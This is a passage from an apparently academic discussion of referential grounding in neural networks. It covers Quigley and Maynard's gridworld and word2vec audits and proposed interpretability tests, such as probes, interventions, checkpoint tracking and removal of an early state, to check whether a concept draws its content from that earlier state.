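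The network's representations of "red" and "west" were accurate enough that adding them would have solved the command, but the network had learned to combine words in some other way. It may have memorised the combinations it was trained on, although Quigley and Maynard list this only as a hypothesis.

Accuracy alone would also have been misleading about a second version of the network, trained directly on the correct coordinates. It succeeded on both withheld commands, with errors of 0.458 and 0.337, but without following the rule. Its answers were 0.458 and 0.334 away from the sums of its own parts, compared with at most 0.057 for practised commands. The first network's result also depends on the limit for success, since it would have passed all eight commands with a limit of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

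#### Why the reason for retention remained uncertified

Quigley and Maynard did not establish that training had kept the second-word mechanism because it contributed to success. Switching it off shows what it does in the finished network, but not why training preserved it. A mechanism can be useful now even if it arose as a by-product of training. Switching off a mechanism that training did keep for its usefulness can also leave performance unharmed, if another mechanism has taken over its work.

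In this case, the researchers defined success as ending within 0.5 units of the target, but the reward also depended on how close the network got. Training might have kept the mechanism because it brought the network closer, whether or not the network ended within 0.5 units. The researchers suggest retraining the network with a reward that ignores the direction word, and adding a comparison to separate the effect of closeness from that of the bonus for success. They had not run either control.

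They also question whether gradient descent counts as selection, since it adjusts one set of weights instead of keeping some variants and eliminating others. Anyone who claims that training selected a mechanism has to explain what the alternatives were and how the mechanism's effects influenced which survived.

This standard is strict, and the distinction between closeness and success seems less important for referential grounding. Both depend on where the target is, so either would give the mechanism a function connected to the target. The reward that ignores direction would be a more informative control, since it tests whether the mechanism arose because the direction word was useful.

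#### Who chooses the standard

The most serious objection to the audit is that the auditor decides what the symbols should mean, so a good result may show only that the network matches the auditor's choice. An auditor of the hypothetical cow classifier could choose either cows or grass as the standard, and the hidden state would match either one well on the original photographs.

Quigley and Maynard accept that stating the standard openly doesn't answer this objection, though it lets others examine the choice and try a different one. Their word2vec audit shows how much the choice can affect the result. They compared the model's word similarities with two sets of human ratings, one for how related words are and one for how similar their meanings are. The same model was within the allowed error for 77.9% of words by the first standard and 54.9% by the second.

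The objection doesn't affect every finding equally, because where a component came from doesn't depend on what "red" is supposed to mean. In the gridworld, the standard also had some independent support, because the reward used the same coordinates as the audit, but Quigley and Maynard chose the reward too. They don't use the audit to explain how symbols first get meaning, and leave that to the theories whose claims it tests.

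### Tests for content that comes from earlier states

Most of these tests examine a finished network. To find out whether a concept took its content from an earlier state, researchers also have to study how the network developed. For example, the robot that practises putting cups on a shelf and learns from a sensor there could form an internal state, E, that occurs when a cup is in view. It could later learn to answer questions and follow instructions about cups, and form another state, C, that it uses in all these tasks even when no cup is in view.

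#### Separating correlated properties

If all the cups in training were white, E might respond to white objects rather than to cups. Researchers could show the robot red cups and white bowls, then change E directly to see whether the robot reaches for an object as if it were a cup. In the study of the counting robot arm, researchers used a related method, shuffling the joint angles to break their connection with the number of balls.

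Quigley and Maynard propose a larger version. They would compare two models that are equally accurate on images, one trained to match images with captions and the other trained by interacting with the world. Both would then do a practical task in which the researchers had removed the usual connection between the captions and what matters for success. They predict that the interactive model would depend less on that connection. They have not run this comparison, and they specified no misleading cues in the gridworld, so it could not test this prediction.

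This kind of test shows what E responds to now, which may differ from what it represents. Under infotel semantics, E could represent cups even if it responds to white objects, just as the cow classifier's hidden state represents cows. To assess that claim, researchers have to change the training.

#### Comparing training runs

Researchers could train two copies of the robot's network from the same initial weights. In one run, the reward depends on whether the cup reaches the shelf. In the other, it depends only on where the arm ends up, so information about the cup is useless. If E forms in the first run but not in the second, and the same happens with many different initial weights, E probably formed because it was useful.

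But the two robots would soon behave differently and so see different things. In a better test, researchers would train both networks on the same recordings and change only what counts as success. E might also form in both runs, just as the number-sensitive units formed in untrained image networks. The researchers would then have to test whether only the first network uses E and makes E more accurate.

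Researchers could also stop rewarding the use of E halfway through training. If E then gradually disappeared, that would suggest its usefulness had been maintaining it. E's survival would be weak evidence against this, because some other benefit might be enough to preserve it. Quigley and Maynard propose a comparison of this kind as a control for the gridworld, but it has not been done either.

#### Following checkpoints

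Researchers could find out whether E appears before C by testing a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved at different points in training. A probe and an intervention on pictures of cups would be enough to test for E. For C, the network would also have to use the same state in tasks where no cup is visible, including combinations it had never been trained on.

If C formed first, it could not have got its content from E. Finding that E formed first would be consistent with grounding but would not prove it, since E may just be easier to learn, or the probe may have missed a weak early form of C. A stronger test would be to prevent E from forming, for example by removing the relevant information from the activations throughout early training. If C then appeared much later or not at all, and removing an equal amount of unrelated information made no difference, E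 would have contributed to C's development.

#### Removing the early state

The last test is to remove E after C has formed. If v is the direction that carries E, with a length of 1, researchers can remove it from the activations x without changing anything else in the layer:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

They would keep the weights fixed so that the network could not learn a replacement. The control should remove other directions that are equally active and informative, not random ones, for the same reason as with the aggregate heads.

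If the robot could no longer recognise cups but still answered written questions about them correctly, E would be part of the sustaining mechanism that connects C with visible cups, but C's role in reasoning would not depend on E. If the robot could still recognise cups, E might have helped to form C without being needed afterwards, as the newborn's preference for face-like patterns helps an infant learn to recognise John. Alternatively, another route might have taken over from E, much as later layers of Othello-GPT partly restored an altered disc. Researchers would have to look for such routes and remove them too.

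Theories of content disagree about whether C would still be about cups if it lost its connection with them. If content depends on the history of selection, C could still be about cups, since removing E doesn't change why training produced C. On Fodor's theory, content depends on a state's current connections, so C's content could change. The test can therefore show what sustains a concept's connection with the world, but we also need a theory of content to determine what the concept is about.

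None of the Othello, orbit or gridworld experiments compared an early input-driven state with a later concept, or removed the early state to test what still depended on it.

| Test | Use so far | Result that would support grounding | Rival explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a floor and a random network for comparison | Run on Othello models | The probe does much better than both | The network doesn't use the information |
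| Intervention on the state | Run on Othello models | The output changes to fit the altered state | The state stands for something correlated with the supposed content |
| Inductive bias test | Run on Othello and planetary orbits | The network generalises a new task according to the expected structure | Fine-tuning, not the original training, produced the structure |
| Withheld combinations | Run in the gridworld | The answer is correct and agrees with the combined parts | The command is close enough to practised ones for a rough estimate to succeed |
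| Separating correlated properties | Run in part for the robot arm and Othello; Quigley and Maynard's comparison not run | The state and the behaviour follow the supposed content | The state follows a further property that the test didn't separate |
| Comparing training runs | Proposed for the gridworld, not run | The state forms only when its information helps | The change in training affected something else that the state needed |
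| Following checkpoints | Not run in these experiments | The input-driven state comes first, and blocking it delays or prevents the concept | Blocking it also removed something else that the concept needed |
| Removing the early state | Not run in these experiments | The concept loses its connection with things, but not after equally large control removals | The early state only passes on information from another state that fixes the content |
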